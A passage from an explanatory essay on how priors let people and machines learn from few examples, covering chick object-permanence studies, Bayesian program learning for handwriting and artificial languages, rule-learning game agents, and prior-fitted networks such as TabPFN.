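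People finished a similar small game in about 3,000 actions, and in 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were. Recognizing the objects therefore roughly halved the actions people needed, but even without it they needed about 600 times fewer than the 2018 program. They still knew about physics, arrow keys and games in general, and had whatever else makes people learn quickly.

Prior knowledge can also lower players' scores. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found the hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

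### Innate or learned

Dubey and colleagues point out that the priors that mattered most also appear earliest in infants. Babies treat objects as connected wholes by about two months, but don't recognize individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. Early knowledge might be innate, or infants might learn it fast.

The best evidence for innate knowledge comes from animals whose whole visual experience researchers can control. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in virtual rooms. Eight chicks had never seen one thing pass behind another. When the object they had bonded with went behind one of two screens, all eight searched mostly behind the correct one. Another four grew up watching an object disappear behind one screen and always reappear from behind the other. After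 thousands of these events, they still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised with normal objects. A Bayesian learner would behave this way only if its prior gave teleporting objects zero or almost zero probability.

The groups were very small, but each chick went through hundreds of trials in the first experiment, and every chick in the second showed the same pattern. Before hatching, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina as compact moving patches. Wood and colleagues suggest that these waves could train the visual system to expect objects, so the result doesn't show that genes specify the knowledge. Visual experience also matters, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump about develop poorer object permanence.

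*Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* argues that disputes over nativism confuse whether a prior is rigid with whether it is built in or acquired. Its example is the assumption that light comes from above, which people use to tell bumps from dents. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* describes how chickens raised with light from below kept this assumption, but adult humans shifted theirs after touching shapes that implied a different light direction. A prior that is present early can therefore still change, and a learned prior could become rigid.

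But machines have learned some of this supposedly innate knowledge from video. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, trained a network called V-JEPA to fill in hidden parts of videos by predicting an abstract summary instead of the pixels. They then showed it pairs of clips, one of them physically impossible, and compared its prediction errors. On a test called IntPhys, the error was larger for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs, and a version trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance. But V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on tests of collisions or of whether solid objects can pass through each other.

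Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained the same kind of network on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by children. The network scored 50% on IntPhys2, a harder test, where chance is also 50%. A larger version trained on more than a million hours of video scored 52%, while people score 96%.

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) did much better with 868 hours of children's video, and almost as well with 132 hours from one child. Their network is given one full frame and a tenth of the next, and has to predict the rest, so it must take the appearance of things from the first frame and their motion from the few visible patches of the second. To find an object, a short hand-written procedure simulates moving one patch and checks what the network predicts will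 move with it. The system judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy and scored close to 100% on most parts of a short physics test. The test leaves out object permanence because the network takes only two frames.

When Aw and colleagues hid equal parts of both frames, performance dropped sharply. The network had learned its knowledge of objects, but it depended on a built-in way of learning and built-in procedures for using that knowledge. These built-in parts are compact enough to fit in a genome. This split between learned knowledge and built-in methods seems to me the most plausible one for people too, although the experiment shows only that it can work.

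Evidence from infants is consistent with early knowledge being either innate or learned. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* reports scans of more than 100 babies, which showed distinct brain responses to different categories at two months. It also reports that a neural network could learn similar features from images. Kemp and colleagues show why early knowledge need not be innate. Their model was given a pair of marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. Its estimate of what bags in general were like became fairly certain, while its estimate for each individual bag remained uncertain. A child could likewise learn that objects hold together before she knows much about any particular object.

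*The New Associationism* (2026) concludes that the success of neural networks undermines the old argument that knowledge must be innate because nobody can explain how it could be learned, but leaves open how many specific biases people are born with. There must be some, since even a hierarchical model needs a prior at its top level.

### Whether a learned prior saves data or moves it

A child who learns a noun from one example has already heard many other nouns, and from them she has learned to attend to an object's shape. Counting only the last example overstates how efficiently she learns.

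Whether a learned prior reduces the total data needed depends on how many tasks share it. If the basketball prior is right, it is worth eight extra throws for each of the five players whose throws produced it, because it uses what the players have in common, which separate estimates would ignore. It also saves eight throws on each later player from the same group, so the savings on seven later players exceed the original fifty throws. But collecting fifty throws only to save eight on one new player would increase the total. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that language models need so much data because they lack human-like biases, and that pretraining can supply new ones. Whether pretraining reduces the total likewise depends on how many later tasks share those biases, though on a much larger scale.

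Comparisons between animals and machines also depend on what counts as an example. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) emphasizes that chicks learn to recognize objects after seeing just one object, while image networks typically need thousands to millions of labeled pictures. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) gave networks the same visual surroundings as chicks and concluded that the networks needed no more data than the chicks. It cites an estimate that brains learn from a new prediction error every tenth of a second. At that rate, a chick awake for twelve hours a day gets 432,000 learning steps daily from its single object. If retinal waves also train the visual system, the count should start before hatching.

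## Learning concepts as short programs

For the number game, Tenenbaum listed all 5,083 hypotheses in advance. A more general method gives the learner a few building blocks, called *primitives*, and lets it consider every program that combines them. A program here is an exact procedure for doing something, such as drawing a letter or producing the sentences of a language.

The building blocks also supply a prior. Suppose each step in writing a program is a choice among eight equally likely primitives. A program with four choices then has a prior probability of 8^−4, or about 1 in 4,000, and one with ten has a probability of about 1 in a billion. Under the weighted bound, each additional choice adds about 21 examples to the number needed to guarantee at most 10% error. Programs are the strongest case for explicit priors because the learner can consider very complicated rules but needs few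 examples when the right rule is short.

### Drawing a letter from one example

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, applied this idea to handwriting. They first built Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including real ones such as Hebrew and Korean and others invented for television. Online workers copied the characters, and the researchers recorded the pen movements as well as the finished images.

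Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a program for drawing it. It builds a new program in four steps:

1. Choose the number of strokes. A stroke lasts from putting the pen down to lifting it.
2. For each stroke, choose the number of sub-strokes, which are the movements between brief pauses of the pen.
3. Choose each sub-stroke from a library of 1,250 primitive movements, with probabilities that depend on the previous movement, and then choose its exact shape and size.
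4. Choose where each stroke begins. It starts partway along an earlier stroke with probability 50%, at the end of one with probability 11%, at the beginning of one with probability 5%, and independently of the others with probability 34%.

Running the program draws the character. Each run slightly varies the shapes, sizes and positions, so the same program produces many versions of the character, much as a person's handwriting varies. A final step turns the pen's path into black and white pixels.

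The probabilities come from 964 characters in 30 "background" alphabets. The researchers cut the recorded pen movements into about 55,000 sub-strokes and grouped similar ones to get the 1,250 primitives. They also estimated how many strokes characters have, where people start drawing (usually near the top left), and how much two drawings of the same character differ. BPL learns its prior from earlier tasks, as in the marble example, but the researchers themselves decided that characters consist of strokes, sub-strokes and four kinds of relation.

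To learn a character from one image, the model has to work backward from the pixels to a program:

P(program, drawing | image) ∝ P(program) × P(drawing | program) × P(image | drawing)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The three factors are the prior over programs, the probability that the program produces this drawing, and the probability that the drawing produces these pixels.

There are too many programs to check one by one, so the model uses the image to find promising candidates. It thins the lines to a width of one pixel and marks their ends and junctions. A simulated pen moves randomly along the lines until it has covered them all, usually taking the straightest path at each junction. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees and retracing a line as a turn of 90, so both are less likely. The model generates up to 150 candidate drawings this way, divides their strokes into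 sub-strokes, and uses the prior to pick the five best. It then adjusts these five to fit the original pixels and uses them, weighted by probability, to approximate the full posterior.

To judge whether a second image shows the same character, the model refits the five programs to it, allowing only as much variation as people's handwriting normally has. This gives an estimate of how probable the second image is, given the first.

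### People, programs and networks on the same test

In the one-shot test, a learner saw a single image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. The ten test alphabets were not among the background ones. Forty people took part, each answering one question per alphabet. Lake and colleagues report these error rates:

| Learner | Errors |
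|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network, trained to judge whether two images match | 8.0% |
| BPL expecting three times the normal variation in handwriting | 11.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |
| BPL limited to one continuous curve per character | 14.0% |
| Hierarchical Deep model, a network designed for few examples | 34.8% |
| Direct comparison of the two images | 38.8% |
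| Guessing | 95% |

Both weakened versions of BPL made at least three times as many errors as the full one. The version with extra variation still has a prior about handwriting, but a wrong one, so its result shows the value of an accurate prior. People answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so they could probably do better than their 4.5% error rate.

The researchers then retrained the models twice, each time on a different set of only five background alphabets. BPL's error rate hardly changed (4.3% and 4.0%), while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%. With roughly 146 background characters, BPL made less than a third as many errors as the network had made with 964. Its built-in structure had replaced a good deal of background data. But BPL also learned from recordings of pen movements, whereas the networks had only images, so some of its advantage may come from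 richer data.

Lake and colleagues also asked judges to tell the program's drawings from people's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When people and BPL each drew nine new examples of a given character, the judges were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 judges reliably beat chance. Judges were right 80% of the time against the weakened version that expected too much variation, and 65% against the one limited to a single curve. Judges who watched films of the characters being drawn were right 59% of the time. For new characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time.

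BPL's posterior usually gave nearly all the weight to one program, so under strict Bayesian updating the model would have drawn each character in much the same way every time. To produce the convincing examples, the researchers instead weighted the programs by rank alone, giving the second-best program half the weight of the best. They attribute the posterior's overconfidence more to the model than to the search.

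### What later networks achieved

In *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), the same researchers reviewed three years of attempts by others. Many teams had made the test easier. Some had their networks choose among characters from different alphabets, which look less alike, and some quadrupled the number of background characters by adding rotated copies. A prototypical network, which is trained on thousands of small one-shot problems, had an error rate of 4.0% with both changes and 13.7% on the original test.

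The table below keeps the original task, choosing among 20 characters from one alphabet, and varies only the background data. It includes a later model from *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020).

| Model | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 4.2% | 3.3% | – |
| Feinman and Lake's hybrid | – | 5.7% | – |
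| Recursive cortical network | – | 7.3% | – |
| Prototypical network | 30.1% | 13.7% | 6.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% |

The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that alternates between two images to compare them, made fewer errors than BPL or people. It trained on four times as many background characters and on randomly distorted copies of them. So a network can match the explicit prior on this task with enough related data. But the prototypical network did very badly when trained on five alphabets, which is closer to the number most people have learned.

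Feinman and Lake kept BPL's stroke-by-stroke drawing but replaced many of its hand-specified probabilities with neural networks. In their hybrid model, the networks generate each stroke based on what has already been drawn. BPL treats strokes as largely independent, so characters sampled directly from its prior look simpler than real ones. The hybrid's new characters have more of the structure of real ones, but their strokes sometimes join sloppily because the model lacks BPL's fixed rules for connecting them.

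Much simpler models than BPL can recognize the characters. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) describes a program that splits characters into strokes and picks the character whose curves match best. It was right 92.25% of the time with 20 choices. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) reports good, "albeit not excellent", classification by a model that had no background training and can also draw.

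Networks have also improved at drawing from one example. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) compares them with people by how varied and how recognizable their drawings are, and reports that diffusion models do especially well. But the networks again had more background data. In *Latent Representation Matters* (2024), which makes a similar comparison, they trained on all but three characters from every Omniglot alphabet, or about 1,470 characters, so the training data included most of each alphabet in the test.

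### Languages from ten strings

BPL's primitives are useful only for drawing. Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, used general-purpose primitives to learn 56 artificial languages, each a set of strings that follows some rule. In one, every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. Nested "if" and "then" clauses in English have a similar pattern, since each "if" needs its own "then".

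The learner has about twenty primitives. They include joining two strings, taking the first character of a string, inserting one string into the middle of another, and flipping a weighted coin. Programs can also call themselves. The learner's program for the language above amounts to this:

*Write an a and a b. With probability 1/3, put nothing between them. Otherwise, run this program again and put the result between them.*

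This program produces ab with probability 1/3, aabb with probability 2/9, and so on through the infinite language. The prior favors short programs. The researchers gave partial credit for near misses when calculating the likelihood. For example, a program that produces aaa gets a little credit for the string aaab, so the search can improve a program that is nearly right.

The learner often needed fewer than ten strings. For the language abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on, the learner was nearly perfect after about ten strings, whereas one that only memorized strings would need about 100,000. A few strings are enough because most programs give any particular string a very low probability.

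The learner also readily concludes that a language is infinite, because "keep adding a's" is a shorter program than a list of permitted strings. The size principle, by contrast, favors the smaller language. Suppose the true language contains only a, aa and aaa, in the proportions 9 : 6 : 4. A program that stops with probability 1/3 after each a gives these three strings a total probability of 19/27. Each observed string therefore favors the finite language by a factor of 27/19, or about 1.42. If the finite language's greater program length makes its prior probability a thousand times lower, the learner needs 20 strings to prefer it.

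The learner needed a few hundred strings to learn a simple English grammar. That is far less than the millions of words a child hears, but Yang and Piantadosi had replaced every word with its part of speech, so the learner had no vocabulary or meanings to learn. Murphy and Leivada objected that the model learns "strings, not structures". In *Reply to Murphy and Leivada* (2022), Piantadosi and Yang answer that the learner uses the strings to infer structured programs, and could not generalize as it does without such programs. The program for aabb does build one pair inside another, as a grammar would. But the tests scored only the strings the programs produced, so a program with the wrong structure could still get a perfect score.

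### Why exact updating is expensive

Yang and Piantadosi's learner needed little data but a lot of computation. They ran it for one minute to seven days per language, dividing the time among datasets of 15 different sizes. For the English grammar, they ran 90 searches in parallel for seven days, which would take about 630 days if run one after another.

Exact posteriors take a long time to compute when the hypothesis space is large, because the learner has to add up prior times likelihood over every hypothesis. The sum is quick for the dark lamp or the number game. But if each step of a program has 20 options, there are about 10 trillion ten-step programs. A computer that checked a million a second would need about four months for these, and about 130 years for twelve-step programs. Programs that flip coins take longer still, because the computer has to follow many possible runs to estimate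 the likelihood of the data. More data rule out more programs but don't make the remaining ones easier to find.

Sampling avoids computing the sum over all programs, because comparing two programs requires only their posterior odds, in which the sum cancels. The Metropolis method, in its simplest form, starts with any program and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the new program is more probable, the method always accepts it, and if it is a quarter as probable, the method accepts it a quarter of the time. In the long run, the search visits each program in proportion to its posterior probability.

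Accepting some changes that make a program worse helps the search escape from programs that no single small change would improve. Yang and Piantadosi also ran linked searches at five "temperatures". The hotter searches accept such changes more readily, so they explore a wider range of programs, and the searches occasionally swap programs.

Even so, a sampler with limited time may miss the best program. Yang and Piantadosi's learner only approximated the pattern of English auxiliary verbs, probably because the pattern is complex and the search was limited. Such a failure can look like the result of a bad prior, although a longer search might fix it. Lake and colleagues had found that general-purpose sampling was slow and tended to get stuck. BPL saves time by using the image to suggest programs. Another option is to do most of the computing in advance by training a neural network on many languages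 drawn from such a prior.

### Learning the rules of a game

A game player has to search for good hypotheses while deciding what to do next. Tsividis and colleagues (2021) introduced theory-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the rules of a game as a program and uses the program to plan its moves. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to agents that also receive advice in ordinary language.

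They used ten simple video games in which colored squares move around a grid. The rules determine how each color moves, what happens when two colors collide, and how the player wins or loses. The prior gives any two colors a 25% chance of affecting each other, so games with few rules are more probable. With five kinds of object, there are more than 10^20 possible sets of rules, and checking them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

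The agent keeps 20 candidate sets of rules at a time. To estimate how well a candidate explains an event, the agent replays its own move 20 times under those rules and counts how often the event occurs. It then proposes changes to one rule at a time and accepts or rejects them by the Metropolis method. With only 10 candidates, the agent sometimes failed to find good rules in time to survive.

The agent also uses the candidates to choose what to try. It favors collisions for which they predict different outcomes, but balances this against moves that seem likely to win.

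Advice enters Bayes' rule as a second kind of evidence:

P(rules | experience, advice) ∝ P(experience | rules) × P(advice | rules) × P(rules)

The agent estimates P(advice | rules) by describing a candidate set of rules to a language model and computing how likely the model is to write exactly that advice. "Avoid yellow" is more probable under rules where yellow kills the player. The language model also answers multiple-choice questions about the advice, and the agent uses the answers to propose new rules.

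Colas and colleagues tested 120 people, each on five games, and ran the agent 20 times in each condition. Without advice, the median player solved the game within ten lives in nine of the ten games, and the agent did so in all ten. A standard reward-trained network did not finish any level within ten lives. Advice written by earlier human players reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. But bad advice did harm. In one game, a person and an agent warned about harmless green squares avoided them completely for three rounds.

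Advice helped the agent mostly by guiding its search. On a scale of learning speed from 0 to 1, removing the proposals based on advice lowered the agent's score by 0.058. When the agent used the advice only as evidence, it still scored 0.030 higher than with no advice. The proposals would make no difference to a learner that could check every set of rules, because they add no evidence. A hint about where to look can therefore greatly reduce the experience a learner with limited computing power needs, even when the hint adds little information.

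The comparison favors the agent in two ways. It receives an exact list of the objects and their positions, while people have to watch the screen. The researchers also wrote its hypotheses in the same description language as the games, so the true rules are always among them. Each run took between an hour and a day on a powerful graphics chip. Colas and colleagues also had a language model, Llama 3.1, play by itself. It never finished more than one level of any game, but it dates from 2024 and newer models have long surpassed it.

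### Tenenbaum's case for probabilistic programs

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that minds start with the ability to model the world and that language comes later. Mice have brains about a thousandth the size of ours and no language, yet they quickly learn to move around and handle objects. He proposes using language models mainly to translate words into probabilistic programs, and leaving the reasoning to Bayesian inference within those programs.

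In one of his examples, people read a description of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged which color would lose more blocks if someone bumped the table. A language model translated the description into code for a physics simulation. The results, averaged over several translations and simulations, predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier model had from pictures. Neither model needed training examples for this task, because the physics was already in the program.

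Tenenbaum contrasts this with a January 2025 study in which language models trained on images often failed to match people's judgments about whether towers of blocks would fall. That study is too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do. Matching people's judgments is also different from being right, as the balance-beam problems showed. The better argument for his approach is that a simulation can answer new questions without new data if its physics is accurate.

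### Who chose the primitives?

In all these systems, people who already understood the task helped choose the building blocks. Lake and colleagues call BPL's strong assumptions controversial "but so far necessary" for learning from so little background data. Tenenbaum concedes that cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code for every domain in which such models predict human reasoning well.

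Yang and Piantadosi have the best defense because they used the same primitives for every language. They also reject the idea that a learner with infinitely many hypotheses has more built into it than a learner with only a few. They compare their hypothesis space to Borges's library of every possible book, which is much easier to describe than almost any single book in it. A list of twenty primitives would certainly fit in a genome.

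But even general-purpose primitives make some rules much easier to learn than others. Yang and Piantadosi's learner has difficulty with the language of all strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, which is simple to describe in English but awkward to build from their primitives. They say an operation that scrambles strings might help. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* points out that their "insert" operation is unlike any operation in the standard ways of storing a list. Yang and Piantadosi included it because it lets short programs express long-range dependencies, which are common in language.

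A learner can often build a missing primitive from others, but this makes its programs longer. If the construction takes 20 extra bits, the weighted bound requires about 140 more examples at 10% error. This increase is negligible for a learner with a million examples, but it could prevent a learner with only ten from learning the concept.

A learner can rely less on its designer by learning more of the structure from data. BPL learned its library of movements from recordings. Feinman and Lake's networks also learned how strokes fit together, but their error rate was higher, at 5.7% compared with BPL's 3.3%.

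Tenenbaum and his colleagues are trying to get a language model to write a small program for each new situation. They tested this on questions about team contests such as tug-of-war, where people judge a player's strength from match results. They then added facts that other participants had made up, such as a player having caught a stomach virus. The language model wrote each fact's possible effect on the match into the program. The resulting judgments were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning only in words.

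This system doesn't need a person to write a program for each task, but its background knowledge comes from a language model trained on far more text than any person reads. Tenenbaum expects much smaller models to be enough if they only have to translate. That may be true, but writing new programs also requires background knowledge, such as how a stomach virus affects an athlete. A model trained on about as many words as a child encounters would probably lack much of it, since the BabyLM models did little better than chance on everyday physical knowledge.

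## Training a neural network on a chosen prior

Learners that write programs need few examples, but every new problem starts another search, which can take days. A trained neural network answers in seconds, but its designers do not choose its prior directly. Several groups have tried to get both advantages by training a network on artificial problems drawn from a prior they wrote themselves. The recipe has three steps:

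1. Write the prior as a program that invents learning problems, such as small tables of data or artificial languages.
2. Run the program many times, and split each invented dataset into examples and test questions.
3. Train a network to answer the test questions after seeing the examples.

The network then treats a real problem as one more draw from the prior. This is a form of *meta-learning*, which means training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones from fewer examples.

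The designers can generate as many problems as they like, so this training uses a lot of computing but no real data. It also adds no knowledge of the world beyond what the designers built into the generator. If the generator contains nothing about medicine, the network will learn nothing about medicine, however long the training lasts.

### Why the best forecast is the Bayesian one

*Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the recipe called the *prior-fitted network*. The network takes a whole dataset plus one new case and outputs a probability for each possible outcome. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a dataset only by processing the examples in its input, which is called *in-context learning*.

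Let D be the examples, x the new case, y its true outcome and q the network's forecast. Training minimizes

loss = average of −log q(y | x, D)

over datasets drawn from the prior. The network never sees a posterior, but the forecast that minimizes this loss is the posterior predictive distribution.

The dark lamp shows why. Suppose a program invents 100,000 dark lamps from the owner's prior, 90,000 with a dead bulb and 10,000 with faulty wiring. The first replacement bulb fails in 4,500 of the first group and in all 10,000 of the second. A second replacement then fails in 225 and 10,000 of these, or 10,225 of the remaining 14,500 lamps. A network that has seen only "one failed replacement" cannot tell the 14,500 lamps apart, so it has to give the same forecast for all of them. If it gives another failure a probability of q, its average penalty is

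−0.705 × ln q − 0.295 × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is 0.693 when q is 0.5 and 0.753 when q is 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.606, when q is 0.705, the forecast the owner got from Bayes' rule.

The same argument works for any prior. Among all the invented datasets with the same examples D and the same new case x, the outcomes occur with frequencies p(y | x, D), which is the posterior predictive distribution. Müller and colleagues therefore rewrite the loss as

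loss = average of KL(p ‖ q) + constant

The constant is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster incurs, because outcomes are partly random. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when the network's forecast equals the Bayesian one.

The designers only need to draw datasets from the prior. The Metropolis method requires the prior probability of each hypothesis and the likelihood of the data, which are hard to calculate for complicated priors. For example, a prior might cover neural networks of many different designs. Drawing a design, then its weights, then some data is easy, but a Metropolis sampler would need special techniques to jump between designs with different numbers of weights.

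Training a prior-fitted network takes a long time but happens only once for each prior. Müller and colleagues report that, once trained, these networks have made Bayesian predictions on small datasets over 200 times faster than earlier methods. They were over 10,000 times faster at forecasting how a machine-learning system's performance will improve during training.

### Predicting from tables

The best-known prior-fitted network is TabPFN, which works on tables. Each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a fact about that case. Given rows with known outcomes, the network predicts the outcomes for new rows. For decades the standard tool for this task was gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

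TabPFN's generator invents a table by drawing a random diagram of causes and effects. At each point, it combines the incoming values, applies a mathematical function and adds noise. It then picks some points at random as the columns and another as the outcome. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that about 130 million tables were invented for training. The prior contains general assumptions about tables, such as that columns influence one another and that some are noisier than others, but nothing about any particular subject.

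The network has grown over four main versions. The dataset sizes below are the largest at which each version had the best benchmark results, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the network's developer, Prior Labs. The parameter counts are for the networks that predict categories.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
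| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 million |

TabPFN-3 can also handle tables with 2,000 columns and 100,000 rows, or 20,000 columns and 1,000 rows. To predict a category, it turns each row into a list of numbers and averages the known labels, giving more weight to rows that resemble the new one. Its training on invented tables determines which rows count as similar.

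The first version of TabPFN handled only clean tables of numbers. The second could also handle categories, missing values and outliers, and was the first network of its kind to beat tuned tree-based models on standard benchmarks. Müller and colleagues report that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, the second version predicted better after 5 seconds than any competing method did after 4 hours of tuning. TabPFN-2.5 matched combinations of models that took 4 hours to tune.

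With a single pass through the network, TabPFN-3 outperforms every other model on TabArena, a benchmark of real prediction problems. On tables with up to a million rows and 200 columns, it also beats decision-tree models tuned for eight hours. A slower "thinking" mode, which uses more computation on each table, leads all models from outside the TabPFN family by over 200 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of comparisons. On the largest TabArena tables, with 10,000 to 100,000 rows, the lead is 420 points, or about 92% of comparisons.

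The wider lead on large tables is surprising, because a prior usually matters less as data accumulate. When a table has many columns, many rules can still fit the data even after 10,000 rows, so a good prior may still help, but some of the lead probably comes from the extra computing. Elo also measures only which method wins, so we cannot use it to estimate how many more rows the trees would need to catch up.

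Müller and colleagues point out that invented data has another advantage: the network cannot have seen the test questions during training. Overlap between training and test data is a serious problem for forecasting models trained on real data. But if the designers adjust the generator after looking at benchmark results, some information about the benchmark still gets into the prior.

### Which invented tables work best

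Each new version of TabPFN changed the network and its training as well as the prior, so its results do not show how much the prior contributes. In *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network separately on each of eleven priors, using 250,000 tasks from each. They tested each resulting network on 16 real classification problems and scored it by ROC-AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. For a yes/no question, ROC-AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

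The nine artificial priors had average scores that ranged only from 0.833 to 0.866. A prior that mixes two kinds of generator had the best average rank, but a different prior had the highest average score.

The other two priors used real tables and mostly did worse. A network trained to predict each table's usual target column averaged 0.781. When the target was a random column instead, the average rose to 0.844. The researchers think that, with a limited number of real tables, always predicting the same column in each one gave the network too little variety.

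The invented tables did not have to look realistic either. One generator labels random data with a nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of similar cases. By statistical measures, its tables were among the least like real ones, yet the network trained on them averaged 0.846. The shape of the tables did matter, and the best of the four shapes tested was 10 columns by 500 rows, which was closest to the proportions of the real problems.

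These networks and tables were small, and the researchers did not tune each prior. Still, the results suggest that a designer doesn't need exactly the right prior for tables if the invented problems are varied enough.

### Three sources of error

In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons a prior-fitted network can give a bad forecast: its prior does not suit the problem (prior error), it has too few examples (context error), or it has not learned to update properly (amortization error). Amortizing inference means doing most of the computing in advance, as these networks do.

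Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time and comes from a batch whose heads rates follow the prior Beta(8, 2). Someone has trained a network on simulated coins from Beta(5, 5), which are usually close to fair. Five tosses of the real coin give three heads.

| Forecast for the next toss | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| True rate | 0.80 |
| Exact updating from the right prior | 0.73 |
| Exact updating from the network's prior | 0.53 |
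| The network's actual output | 0.51 |

The gap between 0.80 and 0.73 is context error, because five tosses are too few for even a perfect Bayesian with the right prior to reach 0.80. The drop from 0.73 to 0.53 is prior error. The last 0.02 is amortization error, the only one of the three that better training can remove.

Hülskamp and colleagues define the errors as averages over many tasks. Their baseline is a forecaster who knows the true probabilities in every task. The network's extra loss compared with this forecaster is

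coverage + λ × (context + amortization + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

Here λ is the share of real tasks that the prior allows. Coverage, transport and off-support together make up the prior error. Coverage is zero if the prior can express every real task. Transport is positive when the real tasks are disproportionately of kinds that are difficult for the network. Off-support is the network's extra loss on tasks that the prior excludes, compared with the closest tasks it allows. It can be negative because a network sometimes generalizes beyond its prior, whereas Bayesian updating can never raise a hypothesis's probability from zero.

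The formula also implies that a broader prior, which allows for more kinds of task, reduces the coverage error but raises the context error, because the examples have to rule out more possibilities. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes another set of networks trained only on invented tables, likewise says that such a network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior.

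To measure the amortization error, Hülskamp and colleagues needed a prior simple enough for a slow sampling method to approximate the exact Bayesian forecast. They took realistic columns from the generator for TabICL, a rival of TabPFN, and labeled the rows with small random neural networks. A network trained on this prior did almost as well as the slow method. The size of the gap depended mostly on which table sizes were common in training.

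Nobody can calculate the exact forecast for the priors used in practice, so the team trained several networks separately on data from the same prior and counted how often they disagreed. The networks all approximate the same forecast, so when two disagree, at least one must be wrong. Beyond about 10,000 invented datasets, adding more reduced disagreement on real problems only from 9.1% to 7.6% of predictions. Making the networks six times larger reduced it from 7.5% to 5.9%.

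The researchers think the remaining errors occur on datasets that are rare under the prior, because these contribute little to the training loss. Unlike exact updating, which is equally correct for common and rare datasets, a trained network is least reliable on rare ones.

Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks reduces this error. The team trained eight full-size TabICL networks for about a quarter of the usual number of steps. The averaged predictions were better than those of a typical single network on all 51 TabArena datasets. For classification, the averaged predictions had an Elo rating of 1552, close to the fully trained official model's 1575.

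### Artificial languages as a prior

McCoy and Griffiths (2025) applied this method to language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They started from Yang and Piantadosi's approach, in which a learner infers a short program from a few strings, and tried to give a neural network the same preference for short descriptions.

McCoy and Griffiths replaced Yang and Piantadosi's primitives with ones that produce more interesting languages. The new primitives include joining strings, choosing between them, repeating a unit, and coordinating two parts of a string. They made the change because 94.4% of 10,000 languages drawn from Yang and Piantadosi's prior contained only one string. This does little harm to a learner that searches for programs, because the data quickly rule those languages out. But a network has to learn the prior from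 the languages drawn, and nearly all of them would have taught it nothing.

Their network was an LSTM, which reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. Unlike TabPFN, it changes its weights when it learns a new language, so the training aims to find good starting weights. Each round of training draws a language and trains a temporary copy of the network on some of its strings. It then tests the copy on other strings from the same language and adjusts the original's starting weights so that the next copy should learn better. They used this method, called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), on 25,000 languages. Ordinary training on a mix of strings from all 25,000 languages worked much less well.

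McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, none of which had appeared in its training. They scored each model by comparing its 25 most probable strings with those of the language. The prior-trained network needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner, while the same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The prior-trained network took between 10 milliseconds and 5 minutes to learn a language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian learner.

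### From artificial languages to English

The researchers then trained the network on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. They measured its *perplexity*, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the network is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

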